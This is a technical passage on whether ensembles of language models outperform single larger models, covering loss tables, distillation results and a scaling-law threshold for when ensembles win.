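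In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to train a language model on only 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the data for each model size, and found that the largest models needed about thirty times the usual weight decay. They then extrapolated the loss to infinitely large models and infinitely large ensembles.

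| Approach | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual regularization, best size tried | 3.75 |
| One infinitely large model, tuned regularization | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 |

An ensemble of just three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for single models. That limit varied by at most 0.02 across repeated experiments with different seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps in the table. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models never reached the single-model limit, even when extrapolated, so the members did have to be large enough.

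This result is the clearest evidence against the idea that a larger network can always replace an ensemble. Poor regularization is a less likely explanation here than in the image experiments, because the researchers tuned the single models thoroughly. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones. That would be feature learning, which random-feature models leave out.

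Distillation nevertheless let one network match much of the ensemble's performance. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models, with a loss of 3.32, to generate extra training text for a single 300-million-parameter model. That model reached a loss of 3.36, while the best ordinarily trained model of the same size reached 3.57. A small network could therefore make much better predictions than ordinary training had produced.

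Ensembles do less well when more data are available. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs and triples of language models with larger single models. They matched either the total number of weights and the training data, or the total training computation. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew.

They explain this by comparing two gains. If $S$ models with $N$ weights each train on the same data, averaging them lowers the loss by about $c(1-1/S)N^{-\gamma}$. Training one model with $SN$ weights instead lowers it by $a(1-S^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$. Here $a$, $c$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants fitted to measured losses. The ensemble wins when

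$$N > \left[\frac{a(1-S^{-\alpha})}{c(1-1/S)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)},$$

provided that $\alpha$ is greater than $\gamma$, as their fits suggest. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, for example, making every model a thousand times larger divides the gain from a bigger model by 5.6 but the gain from averaging by only 2.8. The prediction that ensembles will eventually win assumes that these trends continue beyond the sizes tested. On specialized text such as music notation, chess games and mathematical proofs, where the members disagreed more, some ensembles already beat the larger model.

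Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between ensemble members provides information that a single model's uncertainty doesn't. They estimated the reducible error for each context by comparing a model's predictions with those of a reference model, usually a much larger one. For the larger publicly available models, disagreement predicted this error better than a single model's entropy did. But the reference model stood in for the truth, so the test would have missed any error that it shared with the ensemble.
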